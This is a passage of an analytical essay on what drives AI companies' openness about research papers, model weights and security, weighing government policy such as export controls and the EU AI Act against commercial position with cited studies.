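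Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. That would match Google's reported decision in 2023 to turn research into products before sharing it. But the data combine all companies, and fewer conference papers do not necessarily mean more secrecy. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found that the number of industry-funded papers fell after 2020, and suggested that companies were moving to cheaper and faster ways of publishing.

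### What governments explain

Government power best explains travel restrictions, since no company can stop its staff at a border. It explains less about developers' decisions on whether to release model weights. California's disclosure law applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but they have made different choices about what to release.

In China, official encouragement and American pressure both favour open weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that people who might lose access to foreign chips and models have more use for software they can run and change themselves. They counted forks, the copies programmers make of a project to modify it. Around major American policy events, such as new export controls, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated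 with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot also moved from mixed strategies to more open ones.

This is a correlation, and forks are better evidence about programmers who use open software than about companies deciding whether to release it. Baidu faced the same government and the same American controls, yet kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. Chinese companies do seem to share more in other ways. A preprint found that they consistently published more papers than American companies, according to an article quoted on the blog Roughly Daily.

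China's proposed export controls should eventually provide a better test, because the rules are changing while the companies' founders and country stay the same. The early signs are mixed. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly made open releases soon after the October 2026 announcement. But on 17 October Lambert wondered why Moonshot had been quiet since releasing Kimi K3 on 16 July, and why Z.ai had been quiet since releasing GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Both gaps began before the proposal became public, though leading companies may already have known of it. Two or three months is also not a long gap between releases of large models.

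The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless the developer makes money from them, according to *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025). Constantin adds that the exemption does not cover frontier models, so it gives Meta little reason to release its best models openly.

Requiring openness could also backfire. In Xu and colleagues' model, a leading developer with loyal customers charges them a low fee because it expects to keep them. If the law makes it publish everything, it may expect to lose those customers and so raise its fee while it still can. The harm from the higher fee can outweigh the benefit of openness.

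Governments can influence security as customers too, as Anthropic proposed in 2023, but how much contracts have changed any developer's security is not public.

### How open a company is, and which way it is moving

A company's usual level of openness can have different causes from a change in it. Habibi found that models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than similar models from other for-profit developers. Those companies have a wide range of other products that can benefit from a better model, a range that changes slowly. A model's lead over open rivals can change with every release, and each point of lead reduced the chance of openness by about one percentage point. A lead of roughly 21 points would therefore cancel the effect of belonging to a big technology company. Together, the factors Habibi measured accounted for only 37% of the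 variation in release decisions, so there must be other important causes.

What a company sells is the better guide to how openly it usually releases model weights, while changes in its openness are better predicted by its competitive position. Anthropic has always sold access to its models and kept its flagships' weights closed. Meta became more closed as its models approached the frontier, then released the weights of a model that was already behind it. OpenAI released open-weight models after rivals had made similar ones available for free.

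Papers follow a different pattern from model weights. Google became more secretive about its research in 2023, after ChatGPT overtook it, although the position explanation predicts that a company will open up when it falls behind. A trailing company can give away a finished model without helping the leader much, but a paper about a new method may help the leader most, because the leader has the computers and staff to use it. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to release more weights and fewer papers at the same time, as Google did in 2025.

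Developers have mostly tightened their protection against theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added controls on access to their weights, and even DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, reportedly took its researchers' passports. As models and methods improve, they become more valuable to thieves, more dangerous if misused and more interesting to governments. Nearly every explanation of developers' choices therefore predicts tighter security, so the trend does little to help choose between them.
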